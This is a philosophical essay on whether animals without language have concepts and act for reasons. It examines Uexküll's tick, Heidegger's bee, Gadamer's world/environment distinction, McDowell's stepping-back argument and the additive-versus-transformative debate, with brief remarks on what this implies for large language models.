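# Concepts and reasons without language: animals, and what their case implies for artificial minds

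## The question and the terms it is put in

Philosophers have long disputed whether an animal without language can have concepts and act for reasons. Suppose, for example, that an antelope comes to a waterhole, looks around and starts to drink. When something rustles in the bushes, it lifts its head and runs. The dispute is over whether the antelope has concepts of what it notices and whether it runs for a reason.

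We could say that the rustle triggered the antelope's flight. The antelope heard a certain kind of sound, and it had evolved a nervous system in which sounds of that kind set the legs moving. We could also say that the antelope ran because it took itself to be in danger. This second description gives the antelope a view of its situation, and a view can be mistaken. If only the wind had moved the bushes, the trigger would have worked as it always does, but the antelope, if it took itself to be in danger, would have been wrong.

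Both descriptions can be true at once. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, give the example of a person catching a ball. Physiology can explain each small adjustment of her arm and hand without mentioning any thoughts. But to explain why she moves in just that way at just that moment, one has to add that she saw where the ball was and wanted to catch it. Philosophers call an explanation "personal-level" if it refers to what the subject perceives, believes or wants, and "sub-personal" if it refers only to the underlying mechanisms. Nobody doubts that a physiologist could in principle trace the antelope's flight from ear to hoof. The dispute is over whether a personal-level explanation of its flight is also true, and how closely it would resemble the explanation we would give for a human who heard the same rustle and ran.

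Melis and Monsó give the example of a thirsty gazelle that believes it is safe to drink, then hears a rustle and believes it is not. Most comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species by experiment, also assume that animals have beliefs. Among philosophers, the view that only human beings are rational runs from Aristotle through Descartes and Kant to the present, and Melis and Monsó think it is still dominant. They attribute part of the disagreement to philosophers and psychologists meaning different things by "rational", and much the same is true of "concept".

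### Concepts and content

Conceptual capacities are abilities to think of things as being of a kind or as having a property, such as thinking of a noise as a sign of a lion or of a place as dangerous. How much such an ability requires is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but there is much less agreement about what kind of thing they are.

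Cognitive scientists mostly take a concept to be a mental representation, which stands for something and combines with other representations. The encyclopedia's example is Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and who comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, her beliefs have parts. The same representation of Cathy occurs in both premises, the same representation of being taller occurs in all three beliefs, and her inference depends on how the parts fit together. In the 1970s Jerry Fodor developed this idea into the hypothesis of a language of thought, an inner code with something like a grammar, which need not be a language that anyone speaks. An antelope with a concept of danger would then have a representation that it uses in thinking about these bushes and could use again in thinking about the far bank. Gareth Evans's generality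 constraint sets a demanding standard for how freely such parts must recombine. It holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F".

Other philosophers say that a concept is an ability. To have the concept of a cat, for instance, might be to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett gave a reason for preferring this. An inner symbol is one more item whose meaning needs explaining, and if another inner symbol has to explain it, the explanation never ends; one may as well begin with what the thinker can do. Defenders of mental representations answer that a list of abilities leaves it mysterious how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. (There is also a tradition, going back to Gottlob Frege, that identifies concepts with abstract meanings. For the antelope, the question then becomes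 whether it can grasp one.)

Whether an animal has a concept depends on what ability having a concept requires. If it is enough to tell dangerous things from harmless ones and act suitably, an antelope has a good claim to the concept of danger. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), required much more, namely the ability to make judgements with the concept and to answer for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains that if having a concept involves being able to justify judgements that use it, and if justifying them requires words, then no creature without words has concepts. It also lists two replies. The judgement may only need to be justified, whether or not the creature making it can defend it. Or a creature may be able to identify what justifies its judgement without telling anyone.

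Researchers who work with animals usually ask a more modest question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* explains that they often want to know whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, or sometimes whether it can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. An animal could pass such a test and still fall well short of McDowell's standard. The disagreement may therefore seem to be only about the word "concept", and McDowell partly agrees. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) calls "conceptual" a term of art and allows that someone else might say that an animal's intelligent flight shows that it has the concept of danger. But he still maintains the line between creatures with language and the rest, whatever one calls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on concepts also cautions against treating the disagreement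 as merely verbal, because each account of concepts comes with large commitments about how to study minds.

Thoughts also have content. In "the antelope believes that a lion is in the bushes", believing is the attitude and what follows "that" is the propositional content. This content is true or false, and the antelope could have feared it instead of believing it. A description can fit the facts without stating the content correctly. If I believe that my car is in the driveway, a physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that description is no part of what I believe. Many philosophers therefore hold that a statement of what someone believes should use only concepts that the believer has. By this rule, if the antelope has no concept of a lion or a bush, the sentence about it misstates what it believes, and if it has no concepts at all, every such sentence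 does.

Non-conceptual content is a middle option between the bare trigger and the full belief. A state with such content represents the world as being a certain way, but its owner need not have the concepts required to specify that way. In the standard example, someone can see the difference between two paint chips of nearly the same red but has no concept of either shade, only the concept of red. Similarly, the antelope might hear the rustle, rightly or wrongly, as coming from a certain direction and distance without having a concept of direction or distance. Whether this middle option is needed depends again on what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if having a concept takes only discrimination and suitable action, then any evidence that animals represent the world is evidence that they do so with concepts.

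### Reasons, and three ways of standing to them

A reason, in the sense that matters here, is a fact that favours a response. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, give two examples: the fact that a building is on fire is a reason to leave it, and the fact that it is raining is a reason to believe that it is raining. Philosophers call these normative reasons and distinguish them from motivating reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines as the reasons for which someone acts. The two can differ, since someone may leave a burning building for a reason that has nothing to do with the fire.

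Much of the debate uses an image from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the text of lectures he gave in London in 1956. Sellars argued that to say someone knows something is to place her state in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", and not only to describe what is going on in her. A device that produces the words "This is green" whenever a green object passes in front of it may be as reliable as a good thermometer. On Sellars's account, a person needs more than this reliability to know that the object is green. She must also know that her saying so, in ordinary light, is a good sign that it is green, and be able to cite this if anyone challenges her. McDowell stresses that beliefs, desires and intentional actions also belong in the space of reasons, because we understand them by seeing how they made sense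 to the person who had them or acted. We understand a planet's orbit differently, as a case of how things regularly happen.

The antelope can stand to a reason in at least three ways, and the arguments go wrong when people run them together.

Suppose a horsefly bites the antelope just as a lion begins to stalk it, and the antelope runs because of the bite. The lion is an excellent reason to run, but it is not why the antelope runs. The antelope's behaviour merely accords with a reason, meaning that a fact favours what the animal does, but the animal would have done the same without that fact.

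If there is no fly and the antelope runs because of the rustle, it is responding to a reason, since the rustle is evidence of a predator and so favours running. To respond to a reason is to act or believe in a way that some fact favours, because of that fact. How demanding this definition is depends on what "because" means. If any causal link is enough, a thermostat responds to a reason whenever it turns on the heating in a cold room, and so does the antelope even if the rustle is a mere trigger. Melis and Monsó think that standards loose enough to admit thermostats, plants or digestion miss what philosophers have meant by rationality. They want an explanation that involves the animal's own representation of its situation. On that view, the antelope responds to a reason only if the richer of the two opening descriptions is true of it.

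An antelope that responded to the rustle as a reason would run because it recognised that the rustle favours running. According to Niederl and Virányi, a subject S responds to a reason r as a reason if and only if S cognises r as favouring some response, and makes or attempts that response because of this. An antelope that recognised that the rustle favours running but ran from blind panic would fail the second condition.

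How demanding this requirement is depends on what "recognise" means. McDowell requires that the animal be able to step back from its inclination and ask whether to follow it, and he thinks that only language makes this possible. An antelope that hears a rustle while drinking would have to be able to consider whether to leave the water. Melis and Monsó require that the subject identify its evidence as evidence and assess it in thought, and they look for signs of this in how animals treat sources that have misled them. Niederl and Virányi require only a competent attraction, given the facts, towards the response that the facts favour. They cite Paul Boghossian, who has a strict standard for reasoning himself but admits that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when responding to reasons. A woman who leaps out of the way of a car, for example, has probably not consulted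 her reasons, though she can give them afterwards. This counts against faulting an animal for not applying the concept.

The language requirement is the claim that only a creature with language can have concepts or respond to reasons as reasons. Even if this claim is true, an antelope might still respond to reasons without ever taking them as reasons.

### How perception came into it

Sellars's main target in 1956 was what he called the Myth of the Given. Justifications have to stop somewhere. In an example from Pietroski (1996), a review of *Mind and World*, Sherlock Holmes believes that a snake killed the victim because he believes that the skin bears certain marks, which he believes because of how the skin looks to him. Many empiricists wanted to stop there, with an experience that supports beliefs but presupposes no other knowledge. Sellars objected that no experience can do both. A newborn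 can sense red without having learned anything, but knowing that something is red means classifying it, which takes learning. So if sensing red requires no learning, it is not yet knowledge of any fact. In McDowell's version of the objection, as Pietroski reports it, merely pointing to an experience without conceptual content gives no reason for a belief. It seems to name only a cause, because relations such as implying something or making it probable hold between contents that involve concepts. Davidson accepted that experiences only cause beliefs and held that only another belief can justify one. Evans thought that experience could justify beliefs even though its content is non-conceptual. McDowell rejected both answers and held that perception itself involves concepts, so that a person already sees *that* things are a certain way before she decides whether to believe it.

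If human perception draws on concepts, and concepts come only with language, then an antelope does not perceive as we do. Yet it seems natural to think that an animal and a person can both see a brown tree in green grass, and that evolution has given them much of this ability in common. Christopher Peacocke came to regard this as the most important motivation for non-conceptual content. If animals share such perceptions with us but have no concepts, he argued, then our own perceptions must be at least partly non-conceptual. One could instead conclude that concepts require less than McDowell supposed.

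Artificial systems raise the reverse puzzle, because some can use language but lack the thirst and vulnerability to predators that an antelope has. A large language model is an AI system that engineers train first to predict text, and usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. It can explain clearly why a rustle at a waterhole is a reason to run, but it never drinks and has no predators. Even if concepts require language, language may not be enough for them, so the requirement does not settle whether the model has concepts. Anyone who grants the antelope concepts because of how it deals with thirst and danger has to ask what, if anything, could play the same role in a system that faces neither.

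## Living in an environment and having a world: Uexküll, Heidegger and Gadamer

McDowell's distinction between creatures with language and those without it draws partly on a contrast he found in the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that animals live in an environment whereas human beings have a world. The contrast grew out of the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who did not mean it to set human beings apart.

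### The tick and its signals

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll tried to work out what an animal's surroundings are like for the animal itself. His best-known case is the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal to pass. She is blind and deaf, and finds her way up only because her skin is sensitive to light. Butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she feels about for a spot with little hair and bores in. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. She does not taste the blood. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid at the right temperature. After this one meal she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

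A tick registers much less about a passing deer than a person would. It detects a smell, then warmth, then the feel of hair or bare skin, and has one response to each. Uexküll used the word *Umwelt*, or environment, for everything an animal can perceive and act on. He described it as a piece cut out of the animal's surroundings.

Uexküll wrote that the surroundings from which an observer cuts out the tick's environment are nothing but our own human environment. He compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. Vessey (2024), in *Robert Dostal, Hans-Georg Gadamer, and the Challenge of Phenomenology*, credits Uexküll with the idea that humans live in a world as well as an environment. Marino (2015), in *Aesthetics, Metaphysics, Language*, finds in Uexküll only a difference of breadth between human and animal environments. The gourmet comparison suggests that Marino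 is right, since it treats the tick's environment as a small selection from ours.

Uexküll thought the tick was less like a machine than like the operator of one. A physiologist, he said, sees only a chain of reflexes in the tick, but a stimulus is something that a subject has to notice. He argued that a muscle responds to every kind of interference by contracting, whereas a bell's clapper reacts to heat or acid as any piece of metal would. This proves little, because a smoke alarm also gives the same ring for smoke, steam and dust. The tick's behaviour fits the idea that it is a simple trigger at least as well as it fits Uexküll's view, so he needed more than the behaviour to rule that idea out.

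The philosopher Max Scheler treated the difference between animals and humans as one of kind rather than breadth. In 1928, as Marino recounts, Scheler wrote that animals are immersed in their environment and notice only what bears on their drives, whereas human beings are "world-open" and can turn whatever resists their drives into an object and grasp what that object is. Scheler and Arnold Gehlen both explained this openness without starting from language. Scheler attributed it to what he called spirit. Gehlen, writing in 1940, attributed it to a defect, arguing that human beings lack specialised organs and reliable instincts, fit no particular environment, and so have to build a culture to live in.

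### Heidegger's bee

Martin Heidegger drew on Uexküll's earlier books in lectures he gave at Freiburg in 1929–30, published in English as *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*. He organised the lectures around three theses: the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and man is world-forming.

A stone on a path presses on the earth but has no access to it, or to anything else. A lizard basking on the stone does relate to it in some way, and a cat that catches a mouse has got hold of something real. But Heidegger denied that any animal relates to a thing *as* something. The worker bee is familiar with the colour and scent of the blossoms it visits, but it does not know the stamens as stamens. He insisted that this was not a ranking, since a falcon has better sight than we do, a dog has a better sense of smell, and an amoeba is no less complete than an elephant.

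Heidegger's main evidence was an experiment he took from the biological literature. A bee is placed before a bowl holding more honey than it can take in. It sucks for a while, then stops and flies off, leaving the rest. But if the experimenter cuts away the bee's abdomen while it is sucking, it carries on while the honey runs out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the bee notices neither the surplus of honey nor the loss of its abdomen. Normally it stops because satiation inhibits its drive to suck and lets the drive to fly home take over. He called this condition captivation, meaning that the food absorbs the bee so completely that the bee can never stand back from it.

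The experiment rules out one explanation of why bees stop sucking, but it does not show, as Heidegger wanted it to, that the bee fails to register honey as present. A person who could not feel full might overeat badly and still recognize the soup she was eating. Heidegger also reported findings that fit his view less neatly. After a few hours shut in a dark box, a bee sets off at the old angle to the sun, which is now the wrong direction, but it begins to search once it has flown the right distance. In familiar territory, it steers by trees and houses. Heidegger treated all this as captivation too, and it is hard to say what bee behavior would have changed his mind.

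Then there is the step from bees to animals in general. Heidegger said he chose the bee partly because its behaviour is more remote from ours than that of the higher animals. That makes it a convenient case for his thesis and a poor sample. He raised the obvious objection himself, that animals seem to attend to things when they build nests, rear their young or play, and then answered it with butterflies, crabs and moths that respond to light. (Alasdair MacIntyre would later bring dolphins and chimpanzees against him.)

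Heidegger himself had doubts about the word "poor". Poverty means being deprived of something, and an animal could be deprived of world only if it knew something of world, which he had denied. So perhaps the animal is poor only compared with us. He kept the thesis but treated it as an unresolved problem.

*Heidegger and the Human Difference* (Engelland 2015) defends the difference in kind between humans and other animals without relying on the example of the bee. Engelland argues that an environment is always relative to an organism. A bed of volcanic ash, for example, is just a physical condition until it matters to something. Truth is not relative in this way. If our openness to truth were one more biological function of *Homo sapiens*, Engelland argues, truth would become an attribute of a species, and Nietzsche did conclude that reason is a mere idiosyncrasy of one kind of animal. Engelland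 holds that this position is compatible with our having evolved from other animals.

The argument clarifies what "world" is meant to add to "environment", namely that beliefs can be true or false depending on how things are. But an ability can have a biological function without its objects becoming relative to the species. Eyes evolved, for example, but the distance to the far bank of a river doesn't depend on who judges it. Even if Engelland is right about truth, it would take a further argument to show that no other animal has any share in it.

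Heidegger said in passing that all naming already involves an understanding of beings, that is, of things as things that are. On this account, language depends on the ability to take something as something and does not supply that ability.

### Gadamer's freedom from the environment

Gadamer had been Heidegger's pupil, but according to Vessey he said that Scheler influenced his use of the distinction. Gadamer added a role for language. In Part III of *Truth and Method* (1960), he started from Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that every language is a view of the world, and went further by claiming that human beings have a world at all only because they have language. For him, to have a world is to have an orientation towards it, which means keeping oneself free enough from what one meets to present it to oneself as it is. This ability, he wrote, "is at once to have a world and to have language".

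For Gadamer, a human being rises above the environment by taking up a different posture toward it, free and at a distance, which is "always realized in language". She can do this without going anywhere. Animals can leave their environment and move over the whole earth, he said, without severing their dependence on it. A stork that flies from Germany to Africa has changed its surroundings, but on his view whatever it meets there still presses on it as food, danger or a place to rest.

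Gadamer tied having a world to language because animals make themselves understood to one another, but not about what he called matters of fact. Following Aristotle, he held that an animal's call induces a certain behaviour in others of its kind, whereas human speech reveals how something is. An antelope's snort makes the herd run, but someone who hears a herdsman say that there is a lion by the water may run, doubt it, deny it, or ask how big the lion is. For this to be possible, the lion has to stand out as something with a character of its own, which could have been otherwise. Gadamer held that this requires a real distance between the speaker and the thing. Seeing the lion this way also involves negation, since to see that a thing has one character is also to see that it does not have another.

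Gadamer added that language exists fully only in conversation. When two people talk something over, they place it between them like a disputed object, and the world is their common ground.

Gadamer denied that language confines humans as an environment confines other animals, because any human view of the world can be extended into any other. Someone who learns a foreign language keeps her relation to the world and enlarges it, unlike an aquatic animal that becomes a land animal. Similarly, we still say that the sun sets, though we also know Copernicus's explanation. Gadamer also objected to research like Uexküll's, which treats the human world as one more environment among many. Biologists who study environments, including ours, are living creatures too, but Gadamer distinguished biology from what it studies and held that it does not follow that biology is merely a product of life.

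### Three claims in one distinction

The idea of "having a world" combines three things that could exist separately: detachment from present need, so that hunger or fear does not determine what one notices and does; a grasp of things as being what they are regardless of what one wants from them; and language.

Detachment is the easiest to grant to animals and also the easiest to misidentify. If a thirsty antelope stays back from the waterhole because it smells a lion, thirst no longer controls its behavior, but perhaps only because fear now does, much as Heidegger's bee passes from one drive to the next. A better case would be a young antelope, fed and safe, that noses at a fallen branch, since no pressing need explains its interest. Still, it would not follow that the antelope takes the branch to have a nature of its own.

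Someone can understand that things exist independently of her without being detached from them at every moment. A woman running from a bull is wholly absorbed in her situation, yet she knows that the bull is there whether she likes it or not. Gadamer's account requires that she be able to stand back at some other time, if not now.

Having language takes more than producing correct words. Sellars's device says "This is green" without standing back from anything. Gadamer would have agreed, since he remarked in an essay appended to *Truth and Method* that computers and parrots can give the "right" answer much more quickly than an examination candidate, and that speaking is only speaking if one takes the risk of putting something forward and following out what it implies. Whether a large language model does that is another question. Language in his sense therefore includes the other two abilities,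 because anyone who has it can put a matter of fact before someone else, which requires some distance from the thing and some grasp of it as independent.

The argument about animals has to show the reverse, that a creature without language must lack detachment and the grasp of independence. Gadamer offers much less support for this. When he says that having a world and having language are "at once" the same ability, he states the conclusion without arguing for it. He also cannot simply take it from his predecessors, since Scheler traced the freedom to spirit and Heidegger made language depend on the understanding of beings.

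Some of Gadamer's remarks might be developed into an argument. A matter of fact consists of a thing and a way it is or is not, and sentences display that structure. But if thoughts consist of mental representations that combine, as Fodor proposed, an unspoken thought could have the same structure, and Gadamer does not consider this. He also observed that putting an experience into words helps us cope with it by pushing its threatening immediacy into the background. That is true, but it is evidence that language increases detachment, not that detachment requires language.

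I suspect the best support is what Gadamer says about conversation. If you and I disagree about what is in the bushes, each of us has to separate the thing itself from our own view of it. A creature could learn from such disagreements that things are independent of how they appear to anyone, but we would still need to show that it could not learn this in any other way. Suppose an antelope shies from a log that looks like a crocodile, watches it for a while, and comes back to drink beside it. The antelope may have discovered that the log was not what it had taken it for. Or the look of a crocodile may have stopped affecting it, just as the bee stops feeding when it is full. Gadamer's definitions do not settle which description is right, so we would have to look at what else the antelope can do.

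### Second thoughts, and awareness before speech

Even in 1960 Gadamer granted animals some understanding. He called human conversation a life process and said that in this respect it is no different from the understanding that occurs between animals. He thought human conversation differs because it discloses a world.

More than thirty years later, Marino reports, Gadamer introduced a softer pair of terms. Animals live *together-with* one another (*Mitsamt*), while human beings, thanks to language, live *with-one-another* (*Miteinander*). Gadamer admitted that it is hard to imagine drawing this line clearly within animal behaviour, and that natural drives help shape human behaviour. Marino accepts a reading on which the two ways of living can be distinguished in thought but are interwoven in life.

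Gadamer concedes here that human beings are fully animals and that many cases will be hard to classify, but not that any animal presents things as they are. Another late essay, "Culture and the Word", which Smith (2001) discusses in *Lost for Words*, is as firm as anything in *Truth and Method*. In it, Gadamer holds that nature forces animals' cries out of them, while human words rest on free agreement. Smith objects that Gadamer takes human speech as the model for all language, and turns instead to the critic Walter Benjamin, for whom everything that communicates something of itself has language, even a rock. Benjamin's view would include animals, but language in his sense does not involve standing back from one's needs, so it does not help the case for the antelope.

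Gadamer conceded more in reply to Jürgen Habermas, who had objected that he underrated experience outside language. Habermas cited Jean Piaget's research on children as evidence that we experience the world before we can speak. Gadamer agreed, and added the examples of gesture, facial expression, laughter and tears. He then said that what we share behind our different languages "looks to an ever-possible verbalization". On this view, having a world requires only the ability to acquire words, which an infant has and an antelope does not. But this difference concerns the infant's future, and it is not obvious why that should make its present experience any more an experience of a world than the antelope's.

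Vessey reports Robert Dostal's criticism that Gadamer never took such experience seriously enough. Dostal finds no extended discussion of perception in Gadamer's work, only scattered remarks that allow for an awareness prior to language. He asks what keeps words connected to things if we have access to things only through words.

Vessey answers that Gadamer was right to reject that sort of awareness, at least if it is meant to be rich enough for us to interpret. He proposes that language is first a power of perception and only secondarily a means of communication. A doorknob is something to turn for a human being, who has hands, but not for a cat. In the same way, once we have language, a cup is something to talk and think about as well as something to drink from. Our contact with the cup is still direct, but language has changed what we see in it.

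This is a good account of what language might add to perception, but it does less to show that creatures without language perceive no world. The cat perceives opportunities of its own, and the comparison with doorknobs does not show whether it also perceives the things that offer them. The account also makes it hard to explain how anyone learns to speak. Vessey quotes Gadamer's 1966 claim that a child learning to talk is becoming acquainted with the world itself, not acquiring a tool for labelling a world it already knows. Yet a child who learns the word "cup" from a parent who holds one up must already be able to pick out the cup and attend to it along with the parent, which is much more than the tick can do, even if it does not yet amount to having a world.

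## McDowell: without language no reason is taken as a reason

Gadamer wrote that having a world and having language are one ability, but he gave little argument for it. John McDowell did argue for it in *Mind and World*, though most of that book is about how human perception can justify human beliefs. His answer is that our perception itself draws on concepts, which seems to imply that animals cannot perceive anything if they have no concepts. He spends much of the sixth and last lecture, "Rational and Other Animals", explaining why he does not have to accept this.

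### The argument of *Mind and World*

Together with what it takes over from the earlier lectures, the argument has six steps.

1. Human perception draws on conceptual capacities. A woman who sees that there is a lion by the water uses, in seeing it, the same concepts she would use in judging it.
2. A capacity is conceptual only if its owner can also use it in thinking that she controls, where she works out what supports what and changes her mind when the reasons go against her. McDowell follows Kant in calling this freedom to assess reasons "spontaneity".
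3. Mere animals, meaning animals without reason in this sense, lack that freedom. They do not weigh considerations and then decide what to think and do.
4. So they have no conceptual capacities, and their perception does not draw on any.
5. Their lives take their shape from immediate biological imperatives, such as thirst and fear. Things around them matter as problems to deal with or opportunities to use, and only because of these imperatives does anything count as a problem or an opportunity.
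6. A creature faces a world only if it can hold itself free of such pressures and consider how things are. Mere animals therefore live in an environment, in Gadamer's sense, and have no world.

The claim about human perception is the most famous part of the book, and Hubert Dreyfus later attacked it with examples of skilled bodily activity. But the conclusion about animals does not depend on it. Someone could deny that human perception involves concepts and still agree that concepts require the freedom to assess reasons, that animals lack this freedom, and that they therefore have no concepts. The lecture contains hardly any argument for the most important premise, that animals lack this freedom, and McDowell seems to have expected his readers to grant it.

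McDowell granted that animals perceive, feel pain and fear, and can be clever about getting what they want. In his view, we share their sensitivity to features of the surroundings but have it in a special form, which is different from having animal perception with a layer of concepts on top. He called an animal's point of view "proto-subjectivity", and he thought Thomas Nagel was wrong to suppose that a bat has a full inner life like ours whose character our concepts cannot capture.

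McDowell also allowed that a biological imperative need not have much to do with survival, since many animals have an urge to play. This makes his claim hard to test, because if a well-fed young antelope that noses at a fallen branch is obeying an imperative to play, almost any interest an animal shows could count as an imperative. Human curiosity presumably has biological roots too, so the difference between the antelope and a curious child has to lie in what each can do about its urges. McDowell later developed this point.

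### Second nature

If reason sets human beings apart so sharply, it may seem to come from outside nature. McDowell wanted to avoid that conclusion without saying that the natural sciences can explain what a reason is. According to Marino, McDowell thought modern philosophy kept swinging between two positions. "Bald naturalism" tries to describe our conceptual capacities in the terms that the natural sciences use for everything else. "Rampant platonism" treats reasons as a realm apart from nature, which makes it mysterious how an animal could come to know about them.

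McDowell's alternative relies on second nature, the habits and abilities that people acquire through upbringing and that then come naturally to them. His model was Aristotle's account of how people become good. A child raised well learns to see that a friend's distress is a reason to help. She isn't born seeing this, but an ordinary good upbringing is enough to teach her. McDowell extended the account from ethics to reasons of every kind. On this view, as Marino explains, the exercise of reason is part of our way of living as animals, so we need not think of humans as half animal and half something else.

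Learning a first language is the most important part of this upbringing. A child who learns the word "lion" also learns that lions are dangerous, that a roar is evidence of one, and that danger is a reason to leave. The people around her were already using these connections to argue, warn and explain before she was born. McDowell described a language as a store of what earlier generations had worked out about what is a reason for what. The child also inherits a duty to criticise what is in the store. This duty is supposed to explain how learning a language gives her the freedom to assess reasons, and not just another set of habits.

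The account explains how someone could acquire this freedom by learning to speak, but it does not show that nobody could acquire any of it without doing so. McDowell relied on Sellars for that claim.

### Psychological nominalism

Sellars held that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair", a thesis he called psychological nominalism. McDowell explains in the 2018 essay that Sellars was rejecting a natural picture of how children learn to speak. In that picture, a child is aware of the kinds of things around her and notices which resemble which before she has a language, and only has to learn what other people call them.

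One of his arguments extends his point about "This is green". If telling a thing's colour by looking takes some knowledge of which light is good for it, nobody can acquire the concept of green by itself, just by staring at green things. This is a strong argument against the idea that we acquire concepts one at a time, but a weaker one that concepts require language. An animal might learn by trial and error, without words, that fruit that looks ripe at dusk often isn't, and it would then have some of the related knowledge.

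Sellars also told a story about how people might have got the idea of a thought. He imagined ancestors who talk about public objects, and about what their own remarks mean, but have no words for anything going on inside them. A genius named Jones notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. To explain this, he proposes that something like silent speech goes on inside them. According to this story, we understand thinking by analogy with talking.

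McDowell points out that even if we modelled the concept of a thought on speech, it would not follow that only creatures that speak can think. We could still apply the concept to creatures that never speak, much as physicists once modelled electric current on the flow of water without supposing that current needs water. So McDowell needed a further reason for saying that language makes the difference.

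### Stepping back

Before giving that reason, McDowell corrects the suggestion in *Mind and World* that things can be explained only by reasons or by laws of nature. On that view, an antelope's flight would be intelligible only in the way a planet's orbit is. He now says there are many ways of making things intelligible, and that mechanics was just a vivid example of one that does not appeal to reasons.

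This lets McDowell say that an animal avoiding a predator does what makes sense, given what it wants and what it is aware of. This is especially clear when the animal finds an inventive way to escape. He compares an animal that sees a predator with a person who sees a vehicle bearing down on her, and says both are in some sense justified in taking themselves to be in danger. He even asks why we should not simply say that animals occupy the space of reasons along with us.

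McDowell argues that an animal cannot step back from its inclinations. When something rustles in the bushes, an antelope is inclined to run, and in running it responds to a reason. To respond to the rustle as a reason, it would have to be able to step back from that inclination, ask whether it should have it, and conclude that it should. If it could do that, running would be up to it, even if it still ran. McDowell requires only the ability to do this, so a person who jumps clear of a vehicle without thinking still responds to a reason as a reason.

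McDowell holds that the ability to say how things are lets someone step back from an inclination to act. Someone who can say "there is a rustle in the bushes" can ask whether the rustle is a reason for doing what she feels like doing. A creature that cannot say how things are feels the inclination but cannot ask whether it has a reason to act on it.

McDowell then makes two concessions. One is that animals without language may have beliefs, purposes and even knowledge. He applies these words to them seriously, but without implying that the animals can justify anything. He rejects both Descartes's view that they are automata and the milder view that we credit them with beliefs only out of courtesy. The other concession is that the relation between a reason and what it supports had "intelligible precursors" in the lives of animals before people began to talk.

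McDowell also concedes that "conceptual" is a term of art. Hilary Putnam and Alice Crary have criticised him for using it so narrowly, and he can let them use it more widely. He still holds that only creatures with language respond to reasons as reasons, "at least so far as we know".

The concessions make McDowell's position easier to believe, but they also make it depend almost entirely on the claim that stepping back requires language. They also seem to conflict with another of his claims. A creature that can say how things are must respond to theoretical reasons, which are reasons for believing something. McDowell claims that this brings in parts of the space of reasons that, unlike the simplest practical reasons, have no counterpart in the lives of animals. Yet he has just said that an animal that sees a predator has some justification for taking itself to be in danger. Since that is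 a justification for taking something to be so, it looks very much like a precursor of a reason for belief.

### Does reason add to an animal mind or transform it?

If McDowell is right, human beings share perception and desire with other animals but have them in a special form. The underlying issue, as McLear (2022) puts it, is whether rationality is one capacity among others or changes how all of a person's capacities work.

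Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, gave the two answers the names philosophers now use, additive and transformative. According to an additive theory, we can first explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, and then add the power to reflect as something separate. On this view, a woman at the waterhole would see the lion and want to run just as an antelope does, and a further faculty would monitor these states and sometimes overrule them. In *Essentially Rational Animals*, Boyle defends the transformative view, on which reason changes all our principal mental powers, so that our minds differ in kind from those of other animals.

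Boyle compares the additive theory to Descartes's separation of mind and body, and thinks it has two of the same problems. If perception and desire have nothing to do with reason in themselves, it is hard to see how they could give a reasoning faculty anything to use as a reason, rather than merely trigger it. It is also hard to see why the woman should regard the frightened animal as herself. Her reasoning faculty would supervise the animal's fear as a rider supervises a nervous horse, and a rider does not regard the horse's nervousness as their own.

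These are real difficulties for a crude additive theory. But a defender could say that two distinct capacities can belong to one subject, and that the same person has both the fear and the reflection, just as the same person has both eyesight and memory.

*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a seminar paper abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that the transformative view faces a dilemma, because other animals either perceive in precisely the sense in which we do or do not perceive at all. The paper traces the mistake to a failure to distinguish using perception to gain knowledge from using reflection to check it. An antelope could do the first without the second. Boyle can reply that perceiving takes different forms, just as moving about includes both swimming and flying. This would answer the charge that "perceive" has two unrelated meanings, but it does not yet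 show that reflection changes the form of perception, rather than what a creature can do with it afterwards.

Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, looks to action for the transformation. He starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that a cat slinks along with its eye on a bird because it is stalking the bird, although it cannot express any intention. Marcus argues that animals, like human beings, can know what they are doing when they act. The cat takes a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight because it is stalking. If a creature can act in light of a fact only when it knows that fact, the cat must know that it is stalking. A heart, by contrast, contracts in order to move blood around, but without any knowledge of doing so.

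Marcus may credit the cat with too much here. The cat's goal could control its route without the cat knowing that it has this goal, and it would then need to know only where the bird is and what would hide it. Still, he makes a good suggestion about how humans differ. A person can decide today to catch a mouse tomorrow, then neither act on the decision nor think of it again until morning. Marcus holds that a cat's intention exists only in what the cat is doing, even if that is only waiting or straining against someone's grip. Human intentions can exist apart from behaviour because they are judgements about what to do. He connects this ability with language, but says that he wants to distinguish two forms of agency, not to settle which animals have which.

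### Korsgaard's version

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, describes stepping back in much the same way as McDowell but gives self-consciousness the role that he gives language. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she wrote that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, so that "its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will". A human being can turn her attention to her own perceptions and desires. When she notices a strong impulse to do something, she no longer simply obeys it. She must decide whether it gives her a reason to act, which an animal never has to do.

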